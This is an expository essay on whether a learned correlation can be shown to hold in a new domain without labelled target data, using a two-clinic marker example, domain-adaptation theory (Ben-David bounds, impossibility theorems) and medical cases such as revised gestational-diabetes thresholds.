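# Whether the stability of a learned correlation can be verified in a new domain without labelled data

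## What does it mean for a learned correlation to hold in a new domain?

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, for inferring an outcome from things that are easier to observe. A hospital might infer heart disease from age and cholesterol, and a bank might infer default from an applicant's income. Every such rule relies on a correlation in the data it was fitted to, but people routinely apply the rule at another hospital, in another country, or in a later year. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call a difference between the two settings *distribution shift* or *dataset shift*. Only some correlations still hold after such a shift. Anyone who knows the outcomes in the new setting can find out which ones by comparing those outcomes with the predictions. Very often nobody knows the outcomes, and it is then unclear whether the correlation can be checked any other way.

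A case's *features*, x, are its observed characteristics, and its *label*, y, is the outcome to predict. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) defines a *domain* as a probability distribution over features and labels. The correlation was learned from features and labels in the *source domain*. The *target domain* is the new setting, where someone wants to use the correlation but has only the features. The two domains share the same features and possible labels but differ in how often each combination occurs. In the review's example, the source is heart patients in Budapest and the target is heart patients in Long Beach, California. The Long Beach patients differ in age, and a straight-line rule fitted in Budapest fits them poorly.

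### Why target labels are missing

The most common reason for lacking labels in a new domain is the cost of producing them. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ from those of other machines, so a system trained on those machines' images would do poorly on the new ones. The hospital gets new images without extra effort, but radiologists have to label them.

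Other labels arrive only later, while the model is already in use. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give examples from commerce. A bank may confirm a fraud only when a customer reports it or a chargeback arrives, and a loan default shows up months after the decision to lend. The simulations in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) delayed the labels that reached a monitor meant to detect when a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) fell by more than 5%. The monitor raised an alarm soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but raised none within the simulated period when they were a month late. For mental-health outcomes, a delay of a year is arguably more realistic.

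Some outcomes are never observed because a decision prevents them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made small loans. The company could learn whether an applicant would repay only if its loan officers approved the application. Similarly, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether that person would have turned up for trial. In medicine, if a model flags high-risk patients and doctors then treat them successfully, nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call this difficulty particularly hard.

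### A marker and a disease

Suppose a clinic has tested all its patients for some marker and has also established which of them have a certain disease. Half of them do. The marker is positive in 90% of the sick, a figure that doctors call the test's *sensitivity*. It is also positive in 30% of the healthy, which leaves 70% of them correctly negative, and that figure is the test's *specificity*. For every 1,000 patients the counts are these:

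| | Sick | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker positive | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Marker negative | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Reading along the rows gives the chance of disease for each test result. With the bar standing for "given":

P(disease | positive) = 450/600 = 0.75

P(disease | negative) = 50/400 = 0.125

The obvious rule, "positive means sick", is right for the 450 sick patients who test positive and the 350 healthy ones who test negative, which is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the general formula for accuracy as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), which here is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.80.

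That clinic is the source. The target is a second clinic, which has tested its patients for the marker but hasn't established who is sick. The only available fact about it is that 36% of its patients are marker-positive. We treat all these percentages as exact, so any remaining doubt about the second clinic doesn't come from testing too few people. Tasche (2023) makes the same simplification in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* by assuming samples large enough to determine everything observable.

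### Three ways a domain can shift

The full description of a domain is its joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of features and label. There are two equivalent ways to split it up:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the first clinic, the share of patients who are both positive and sick can be calculated as 0.6 × 0.75 or as 0.5 × 0.9, and both equal 0.45. The two factorisations are interchangeable within a single domain, but the choice matters between domains because each suggests a different factor that might stay the same while the other changes. A conditional distribution that is the same in source and target is *stable*.

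*Covariate shift* means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) is stable. Kouw and Loog's example is a pollster who stands in a city's main square and asks whether the city is overpopulated. People from the crowded centre are over-represented there and mostly say yes. If where people live affects their answers in the same way for those in the square and those at home, the relation the pollster finds between residence and answer holds across the city, even though the sample has the wrong mix of people.

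Under *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) is stable. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it classifies 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia may look the same on an X-ray as it did in August but be far more common. If so, a patient with a cough is much more likely to have pneumonia in January than in August. Label shift therefore normally changes P(y|x), which covariate shift holds fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out an exception, which is that both assumptions can hold at once when the features completely determine the label.

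Medical textbooks often assume label shift without naming it. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as inherently stable and to expect only the predictive values, such as P(disease | positive), to change with prevalence. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think this is too optimistic. A test tends to detect advanced disease more easily than early disease, so its sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is in the people tested. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In their hypothetical case, a family doctor reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One compared hospital patients with orthopaedic controls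 and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The other studied the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first report, but 50% based on the second.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x). It can happen because the label's meaning changes, as when a hospital broadens what it counts as a "complication" of flu, or because of a factor nobody recorded. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) argues that such changes are common in tabular data (rows of recorded attributes) because of missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas in image recognition people label the same picture consistently and mostly the pictures change.

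Published definitions of covariate shift and concept shift vary. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found one definition that uses "covariate shift" for a change in P(y|x), the reverse of the usual sense. Their own definition of concept shift is narrow. Where the features cause the label, it requires P(x) to stay fixed while P(y|x) changes. The broader sense, any change in P(y|x), is more useful for asking whether a correlation holds, though it makes most label shift a special case of concept shift. If some kind of input never occurs in the source, the source has no P(y|x) for it, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that a "change" in P(y|x) is then ill-defined. This problem does not arise for the two clinics, since both have positive and negative patients.

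Which shift to expect depends partly on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Moreno-Torres and colleagues even restrict covariate shift to the first kind of problem and label shift to the second. The marker could be either a cause or an effect of the disease. If it records an exposure, say to a solvent that brings on the disease, the natural guess is that exposure became rarer and its effect stayed the same. If it is a symptom, such as a protein that diseased tissue releases, the natural guess is that the disease became rarer but produces the symptom as often as before. The table gives no reason to prefer either guess, and the two lead to different accuracies for the second clinic.

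### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a correlation "still holds" may mean that P(y|x) is unchanged, that the model is as accurate as before, that the inputs look as they used to, or that it is possible to learn a good predictor for the target. These are different claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for another. It helps to write out what accuracy consists of:

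accuracy = sum over x of P(x) × P(the rule is right | x)

For the first clinic this is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.80. The rule is more reliable for negative patients than for positive ones, so the total depends on the proportion of each.

An unchanged P(y|x) does not guarantee unchanged accuracy. At a clinic that admitted only marker-positive patients, the rule would be right 75% of the time, even though a positive result would mean exactly what it meant before. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) studies a real drop in accuracy that could have several causes. A model that predicts employment from demographic data was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, or people of kinds that are rare in West Virginia. Or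 people with the same demographics might have a different chance of being employed there, which would mean that the correlation itself had changed. Reweighting the old data could help if the mix of people changed, while a changed correlation may call for new labels or new features. The paper's method divides the drop among the three explanations, but it needs some labels from Maryland.

Accuracy can also stay level while P(y|x) changes a lot. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is right 80% of the time at any prevalence. But if the share of patients with the disease falls from half to a tenth, the chance that a patient who tests positive is sick falls from 80% to about 31%. Van Calster and colleagues report a similar problem with EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001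 and 2011. Its ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the growing error in its risk estimates. The model put average mortality at 5.6% at the start, when the true figure was 4.1%, and at 7.6% by the end, when the true figure was 2.8%.

Inputs can be checked without labels, which is probably why practitioners use input drift as a proxy for lost performance, even though Leest and colleagues note that the two correlate only weakly. They give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave and low activity may still predict leaving as it did before. But a failed database join may instead have filled in zeros for users who are as active as ever. Then the number of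 people who leave stays the same, and a recorded zero no longer predicts much. The same change in the inputs can therefore occur whether or not the correlation still holds. The correlation can also break while the inputs stay the same, as when a hospital redefines "complications" without any change in its patients. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, call for a monitor that raises no alarm when an input shift is harmless, because only some shifts degrade a model.

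Whether a good predictor can be learned in a new domain depends on the best rule available there, which may not be the old one. In a clinic where half the patients are sick and the marker is positive in 30% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, the rule "positive means sick" would be right only 20% of the time, and its opposite 80%. The correlation has reversed, but the marker is as informative as before to anyone who knows about the reversal. In the clinic that admits only positive patients, by contrast, P(y|x) is unchanged, but no rule based on the marker can be right more than 75% of the time.

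### Stable, and verified to be stable

The correlation is stable if P(disease | positive) is the same in both clinics' distributions, whether or not anyone knows it. Someone has verified stability when the data, together with assumptions there is good reason to accept, rule out a change large enough to matter. With plenty of target labels this is routine, because the second clinic can examine its positive patients and count how many have the disease. Without labels, verification depends far more heavily on the assumptions, so a check is only as good as the reasons for accepting them.

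Good results elsewhere don't show that a correlation holds in a new domain. Van Calster and colleagues object to the phrase "validated model" for this reason. In their view, a favourable test at one outside hospital describes only that hospital at that time, and even good results from tens of locations would not guarantee good results at the next. They recommend a local validation study before use, which requires local labels. None of this is evidence that a given correlation has failed, because a correlation can be stable even where nobody can show that it is.

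For the second clinic, the source table and the 36% settle only one of the four claims. The claim that the inputs are unchanged is false, because the share of positive tests fell from 60% to 36%. A positive patient there may still have a 0.75 chance of being sick, the rule may still be right 80% of the time, and a better rule may be available. The clinic can't determine any of this from its test results, because different numbers of sick patients are compatible with the same 36%.

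## Why can unlabelled target data not settle the question alone?

The second clinic has the first clinic's full table and knows that 36% of its own patients are marker-positive. Consider two hypotheses about who is sick there. On the first, the correlation is stable, so 75% of the positive patients and 12.5% of the negative ones have the disease. The second hypothesis flips every label: everyone who is sick on the first is healthy on the second, and the other way round. For every 1,000 patients:

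| | Positive, sick | Positive, healthy | Negative, sick | Negative, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 270 | 90 | 80 | 560 |
| Flipped | 90 | 270 | 560 | 80 |

Both rows have 360 positive patients and 640 negative ones, and the clinic sees only these counts. The rule "positive means sick" is right for 270 + 560 = 830 patients if the correlation is stable, but for only 90 + 80 = 170 if the labels are flipped. With two possible labels, flipping them all reverses whether each prediction is right, so an accuracy of *a* becomes 1 − *a*.

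### Why no test can tell the two apart

A more sophisticated analysis of the same data would not help. The clinic can compute an average, a drift score or the output of another model, but only from the source data and the target inputs. The source data are the same under both hypotheses, which disagree only about the target, and the target inputs follow the same distribution under both. Any statistic computed from these data therefore has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so its value cannot be evidence for one over the other.

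This also applies to tools that look inside the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) studies a monitor that splits each prediction into the contributions of each feature and tracks changes in those contributions. The contributions depend on the model and the inputs, so flipping the labels does not change them. The paper reports as a negative result that its monitor cannot reveal concept shift.

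Suppose now that a test has to answer "stable" or "flipped", and that each hypothesis has a prior probability of one half. Let *q* be the probability that the test answers "flipped". Because the data have the same distribution either way, *q* is the same on both hypotheses. The test errs with probability *q* if the correlation is stable and with probability 1 − *q* if the labels are flipped:

P(error) = ½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*) = ½

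So the test does no better than a coin toss, whatever the sample size. Testing a million more patients would give a more precise estimate of the 36%, but it would not favour either hypothesis.

*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, August 2026) gives this proof for image classifiers whose labels change meaning while the images stay the same. The proof also covers tests that use randomness, and the cases need not be independent of one another, as long as both hypotheses give the whole sequence of inputs the same probabilities. If the priors are unequal, the best strategy is always to choose the hypothesis with the higher prior, and the probability of error is then the smaller prior. Someone who was 90% sure of stability before studying the inputs should still be 90% sure afterwards, and will be wrong 10% of the time with this strategy.

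Flipping every label is only the most vivid choice of alternative. The rule's accuracy in the second clinic is

accuracy = 0.36 × P(disease | positive) + 0.64 × (1 − P(disease | negative))

and the test results put no limit on either conditional probability. Each could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the accuracy.

### Accuracy is as hard to identify as the correlation

A clinic might want to know only a classifier's accuracy in the target domain, not P(y|x) itself, but in general accuracy is no easier to determine from unlabelled data. A quantity is *identifiable* if the observable distributions, together with any stated assumptions, fix its value uniquely. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that, for arbitrary classifiers, target accuracy is identifiable exactly when P(y|x) in the target is (Proposition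 1).

P(x) and P(y|x) together determine any rule's accuracy. But if two versions of P(y|x) both fit everything observed, there is a rule whose accuracy cannot be determined. This rule predicts "healthy" wherever the first version makes disease more likely than the second does, and "sick" wherever the first makes it less likely. On each of these inputs, the rule is wrong more often under the first version than under the second. Its total error is therefore higher under the first version, and the data don't determine which error is the real one.

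The rule used in the proof must be chosen carefully because some rules are equally accurate under both hypotheses. For example, under one alternative to the stable hypothesis, 190 of the 360 patients who test positive are sick and all those who test negative are healthy. The rule "positive means sick" is then right for 830 patients, the same number as under the stable hypothesis. The proof instead uses the rule that calls everyone healthy, because disease is more likely under the stable hypothesis for both test results. That rule is right for 650 patients under the stable hypothesis and 810 under the alternative.

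It is also possible to work backwards from accuracies to the correlation. "Positive means sick" and "everyone is healthy" differ only in what they predict for positive patients. If someone somehow knew that the first rule was right 83% of the time and the second 65%, the gap of 18 points would have to come from the 36% who test positive. Writing *p* for P(disease | positive), the first rule is right for a share *p* of them and the second for 1 − *p*:

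0.36 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.18, so *p* = 0.75

A method that could determine any rule's accuracy without labels would also reveal the correlation. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor for the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues had shown in 2010 that finding this predictor is impossible without further assumptions.

No single method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data works for every kind of shift. Given the same source data and target inputs, a method returns the same estimate. If two different shifts could have produced those data and they imply different accuracies, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. Garg and colleagues give an example with no flipped labels. The feature follows one bell curve for each label, and the target mixes the two curves in new proportions. Either covariate shift or label shift could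 have produced that mixture, but every classifier's error differs between the two. A method that estimates the error correctly under one shift will therefore be wrong under the other, even if its user knows that one of the two occurred. Garg and colleagues also propose their own estimator, and they accept that it too must fail on some shifts.

A cautious clinic could try giving vaguer answers by using *prediction sets*, in which the model returns every label that seems plausible for each case. The set should contain the true label at a chosen rate, say 90%, within every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a lack of target labels can make these sets too large. It constructs two target distributions with identical inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only among inputs that score as typical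 of it, and in the other it also occurs among inputs that score as atypical. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two, so a rule that guarantees 90% without target labels must reach it in both. The rule therefore has to list the class for many atypical inputs, even though those extra labels are unnecessary in the first distribution. Returning every label for every case is always safe, but it gives patients no information about whether they are sick.

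### When the definition of the disease changes

A marker's correlation with the label seldom reverses as it does in the flipped-label example, and whatever changes P(y|x) in practice may also change the inputs. Many drift detectors rely on this. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that use no labels monitor P(x) on the assumption that it often changes at the same time as P(y|x), and they miss concept shift when the inputs stay the same.

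A change of definition can have this effect, as with the hospital's flu complications. Lamaakal and colleagues add the example of a factory that revises its tolerance for defective parts, so that the same photograph of a part gets a different label. Medicine has well-documented examples because committees revise diagnostic standards, and researchers can apply the old and new standards to the same patients.

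Gestational diabetes is high blood sugar in pregnancy, and countries use different thresholds to diagnose it. New Zealand's current standard is a fasting glucose of at least 5.5 mmol/L, or at least 9.0 two hours after a sugary drink. A proposed revision lowers the fasting threshold to 5.3 and replaces the two-hour reading with a one-hour reading of at least 10.6. Liu, Harding and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Impact of Revising the Diagnostic Criteria for Gestational Diabetes*, applied both standards to 3,921 women. Of these, 151 met both, 125 met only the new one and 83 met only the old one. The distribution of readings, P(x), is identical under both standards because the women are the same, but 208 of them have a different label.

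Suppose a model reproduces the old standard perfectly from the glucose readings. After the revision, it would still be right about 94.7% of the women, but 83 of the 234 women it flags, more than a third, would no longer have the diagnosis, and it would miss 125 of the 276 who now do. Monitoring the readings could not detect these errors, because the readings haven't changed.

The women came from a trial whose two groups correspond closely to the two hypotheses. In *Lower versus Higher Glycemic Criteria for Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes*, Crowther, Samuel and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned women to one of two sets of thresholds. All of them had already taken the same glucose test, according to *Gestational diabetes detection thresholds and infant growth, nutrition, and neurodevelopment*, a follow-up study of their children. The readings in the two groups therefore differed only by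 chance, but doctors diagnosed 15.3% of the women in the lower-threshold group and 6.1% in the other. Someone who had one group's readings but not its diagnoses could not have worked out which thresholds its doctors were using.

Thyroid cancer is an even closer parallel to the example of the marker and the disease. Pathologists used to classify a certain slow-growing, encapsulated tumour as cancer, but later moved it to a new, non-cancer category called NIFTP. *Significance of RAS Mutations in Thyroid Benign Nodules and Non-Medullary Thyroid Cancer* describes a 2013 series, from before the change, in which 50 of 61 patients with a mutation in the RAS genes had cancer, or 82%. Of those cancers, 29 were non-invasive and encapsulated. If all 29 moved to the new category, the same mutation in the same patients would mean a 34% chance of cancer. That figure is hypothetical, but Khan and Zeiger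 (2020) describe an actual recalculation in *Thyroid Nodule Molecular Testing*. In one group of patients, the share of positive results on a commercial genetic test that correctly indicated cancer fell from 42% to 33% once NIFTP counted as benign.

These changes are much milder than a complete reversal, but the proof does not depend on their size. A test that must choose between the old and new thresholds from glucose readings alone is wrong half the time, just as it is for flipped labels. The examples are weaker because committees announce their decisions, so a hospital will normally hear of a new guideline. Lamaakal and colleagues note that their proof does not cover such side information. But the hospital then learns of the change from the guideline, and the unlabelled data still do nothing to reveal it.

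Other changes come without warning because nobody recorded their cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, investigated natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common kind. Their finding does not show that such changes usually leave P(x) unchanged, but the argument doesn't require that. The two hypotheses about the second clinic must agree on its P(x), which can differ from the first clinic's.

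### What remains possible without labels

This argument does not make a stable correlation unlikely. It concerns what the clinic would observe under each hypothesis, not how plausible each one was beforehand. Someone who knows that both clinics use the same laboratory and the same definition of the disease, and draw on similar populations, may have excellent reasons to dismiss the flipped labels. Those reasons come from knowledge of the clinics, and the 36% does not strengthen them.

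The argument is also compatible with detecting a change in P(x), which Garg and colleagues describe as difficult but possible, both in theory and in practice. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) finds that a change in P(x) can be detected without labels, whether or not P(y|x) also changes, but that a change in P(y|x) alone cannot. Detecting a change in P(x) still does not show whether the correlation has changed too, since both rows of the first table are consistent with the fall in positive tests.

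The limit also stops applying once an assumption links the two domains. Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a known bound on how far the two distributions differ, because each of these shrinks the set of targets that fit the observations. Sometimes the set becomes small enough to determine the accuracy. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes that within each demographic group only the share of positive labels changes. A classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each group are then the same in the target as in the source, and the only other number needed to calculate its accuracy for a target group is that group's share of positive labels. Under the same assumption, unlabelled target data are enough to estimate that share, so the accuracy can be computed without target labels. If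 the sensitivity has in fact changed, the calculation still produces a number, and the target inputs may not show that it is wrong.

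## Is it enough that the new inputs resemble the old ones?

Similarity of the inputs is the easiest link between two domains to check, because it needs no labels. If the second clinic's patients looked just like the first clinic's, many people would expect the marker to work equally well there. The best-known theorem on the subject shows what this expectation leaves out. Shai Ben-David and three colleagues published it in 2006, and Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives it in a simple form:

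target error ≤ source error + d + λ

This holds for every rule in a *model class*, the set of rules under consideration, such as all those that compare one measurement with a cut-off. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. The *input distance*, d, is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules. The *joint error*, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

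The proof is short. Let h be the rule in use and h* the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most d more often in the target than in the source. And wherever they disagree in the source, at least one of them is wrong. So:

target error of h ≤ target error of h* + disagreement in the target

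≤ target error of h* + disagreement in the source + d

≤ target error of h* + source error of h* + source error of h + d

The first two terms of the last line add up to λ. The same argument works with the domains swapped, so the two errors differ by at most d + λ.

### Only one of the two terms is measurable

For the two clinics, the marker allows only four rules: "positive means sick", its opposite, "everyone is sick" and "everyone is healthy". Any two of these disagree about the positive patients, the negative patients or everybody. Positive patients make up 60% of the first clinic and 36% of the second, so d = 0.24.

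With more complicated features, finding d becomes a classification problem. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, explain that one can pool the inputs from both domains and look for the rule that best distinguishes source from target. One minus the sum of that rule's two error rates is d. For the clinics, the best rule guesses "first clinic" for a positive patient and "second clinic" for a negative one. It misclassifies 40% of the first clinic's patients and 36% of the second's, so d is 1 − (0.40 + 0.36) = 0.24. With finite samples this is only an estimate, but it becomes accurate as the samples grow, provided the model class has a finite *VC dimension* (the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way). The value of d also depends on the model class. A flexible class may separate two samples that a linear class cannot,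 which makes d much larger.

No such procedure exists for λ, because it contains a target error. The two hypotheses about the second clinic, that the correlation is stable and that every label has flipped, show how much this matters:

| | d | λ | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Flipped | 0.24 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.83 |

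The limits are for the rule "positive means sick", whose source error is 0.20. Under the stable hypothesis, that rule also has the lowest joint error, λ, which is 0.20 + 0.17. Under the flipped hypothesis, "everyone is sick" has the lowest, at 0.50 + 0.35. Both limits are loose, and the limit of 1.29 rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even when the correlation is stable, λ is well above zero because the marker makes mistakes at both clinics. Leaving out λ would give a limit of 0.44, which is far too low if the labels have flipped. Later theorems use other measures of distance, but most of the ones Redko and colleagues tabulate also contain a term that cannot be estimated from this kind of data.

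### Odd and even points

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a case in which d is almost zero and the learned rule is almost always wrong. It uses 2n equally spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 2n − 1. The n odd-numbered points are the source inputs, all with label 0, and the n even-numbered points are the target inputs, all with label 1. The model class consists of thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right.

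Two thresholds disagree about the points between their cut-offs. Odd and even points alternate, so any such stretch contains at most one more of one kind than of the other, and the two shares differ by at most 1/n. Therefore d = 1/n. (The 2010 paper doubles the difference in its definition, which makes it d = 2/n.)

To find λ, suppose that k odd and k even points lie to the left of the cut-off. The threshold misclassifies k source points and n − k target points, so its two error rates add up to 1. Moving the cut-off just past the next even point corrects one more target prediction without adding a source error. No cut-off gives a lower total, so λ = 1 − 1/n.

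With 100 points in each domain, d = 0.01 and λ = 0.99. Any threshold without source errors must have all the odd points to its right, so it classifies at most one target point correctly. Its target error is therefore 99% or 100%, even though no pair of thresholds can distinguish the two sets of inputs by more than one percentage point. A richer model class would not help. Adding the rule "even points are 1, odd points are 0" would reduce λ to 0, but that rule also separates the domains perfectly, so d would rise to 1.

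The example satisfies covariate shift trivially, because no input occurs in both domains and so there is none for which P(y|x) could differ. It lacks *overlap*, which requires every kind of input in the target to occur in the source too. Giving the even points a tiny probability in the source would technically restore overlap, but a sample of ordinary size would still miss them. Ben-David and colleagues think realistic problems are often like this. When the possible inputs far outnumber the sampled ones, the two samples will rarely share an input, and without a shared input any labels are consistent with covariate shift.

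### When reweighting helps and when it does harm

Many methods *reweight* the source data, so that source cases count for more if similar cases are common in the target. Ben-David and colleagues give two examples with the same source data and target inputs. Reweighting works perfectly in one and fails completely in the other.

In a version with concrete numbers, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and all the others have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, and the model class again consists of thresholds. Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies only the tenth of source inputs above 0.9 but predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting gives no weight to source inputs below 0.9. The remaining ones all have label 1, so the cut-off moves up to 1 and the model predicts 1 for every target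 input.

| True target labels | d | λ | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

An analyst sees the same data in both cases, so nothing in the data indicates which method to use.

The second case violates covariate shift, since inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Someone with good reason to believe in covariate shift could therefore dismiss that case and reweight with confidence. Interleaving the points above 0.9, so that the source has only odd points there and the target only even ones, removes the violation. Both sets of target labels are then compatible with covariate shift.

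### Two impossibility theorems and a positive result

The repaired example is the core of the proof of Theorem 1, which states that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. For either labelling of the even points, λ is at most 0.2, because a cut-off at 1 suits the first labelling and a cut-off at 0.7 suits the second. The construction also works with much smaller values. But the two labellings are opposites, like the stable and flipped hypotheses about the second clinic, so any rule's two possible target errors sum to 1 and the data cannot show which one applies. Therefore, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling gives the algorithm a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The theorem applies to any model class that contains something like a set of thresholds.

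Theorem 2 establishes the same conclusion about covariate shift and a small d. Its proof uses the original odd and even points, but the even points' labels can be either all 1s or all 0s. The theorem covers every model class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of possible inputs.

If d and λ are both small, an algorithm need only choose the rule with the lowest source error, and the inequality at the start of this section limits its target error. The covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary, and it cannot replace either of the other two conditions. Such an algorithm does not have to adapt to the target, and Ben-David remarks that guarantees for algorithms of this kind indicate when domain adaptation is not needed.

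We still need a way to know that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues say that an expert in the field should be able to judge a good assumption for a particular task. Here, a doctor would have to judge whether some single rule works well at both clinics, which is very close to the question the second clinic wanted to answer.

### How much data covariate shift can require

Covariate shift is more useful when there is real overlap, but the amount of data needed can still be enormous. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved this under assumptions that look very generous. Ben-David spells them out. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, and the analyst knows a very simple model class (of VC dimension 1) that contains a rule with no target errors. For some such classes, no algorithm can reliably find a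 good rule if the source and target samples together number fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

where N is the number of possible inputs, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

If 40 yes-or-no answers describe each patient, there are about 1.1 trillion possible patients. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 940,000 cases, or about 960 million with 60 answers. As in the birthday problem, few inputs are likely to occur twice in a sample much smaller than √N, so the analyst rarely sees a target input whose label is known from the source. The clinics do not face this difficulty because the marker has only two possible values.

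Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect. The difficulty disappears if the known class contains a rule with no *source* errors. Every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, so a rule's target error is at most twice its source error, and enough labelled source data will make both small. It also helps if the boundaries between labels run through regions with few cases. Giving each target case the label of its nearest source neighbour then works reasonably well, although the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

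These are all worst-case results, and the worst case may be rare in practice. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) study the average case in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They still assume covariate shift, along with a known probability for each combination of source inputs, target inputs and labelling rule. The best strategy is to predict the most probable label for each target input, given all the data. Its expected error is one minus the average probability of the predicted label. They also prove that the remaining uncertainty about the target labels, measured as entropy, sets a minimum on the error of any algorithm.

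By this standard, d can be very misleading. In one of their examples, the source inputs lie on one line segment and the target inputs on another, and d has its maximum value of 1. But the boundary between the labels always passes through the middle of the target segment, so the unlabelled target inputs show where it is, and a single labelled source case shows which side is which. With enough data, the best algorithm makes no errors. In another example, swapping source and target raises the lowest achievable average error from 0 to 25%, although d is by definition the same in both directions.

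The average-case analysis is more realistic about rare disasters, but it requires knowing the probabilities in advance. For the even points, as for the flipped labels, the lowest expected error is the smaller prior probability, regardless of the data. The unlabelled inputs on the segment were informative only because the analyst already knew how their position related to the boundary.

### Training the inputs to look alike

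Engineers can reduce d as well as measure it. Many neural-network methods learn a *representation*, a transformed version of the features, that has nearly the same distribution in both domains and still predicts the source labels well. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains its representation against a second network that tries to classify each case as source or target. When training succeeds, the source error and d are both close to zero.

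However, λ can grow in the process. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that a representation never has a larger d or a smaller λ than the original features. The rules that use the representation are a subset of those available before, so there are fewer pairs that might disagree, which can lower d, but also fewer candidates for a rule that works in both domains, which can raise λ.

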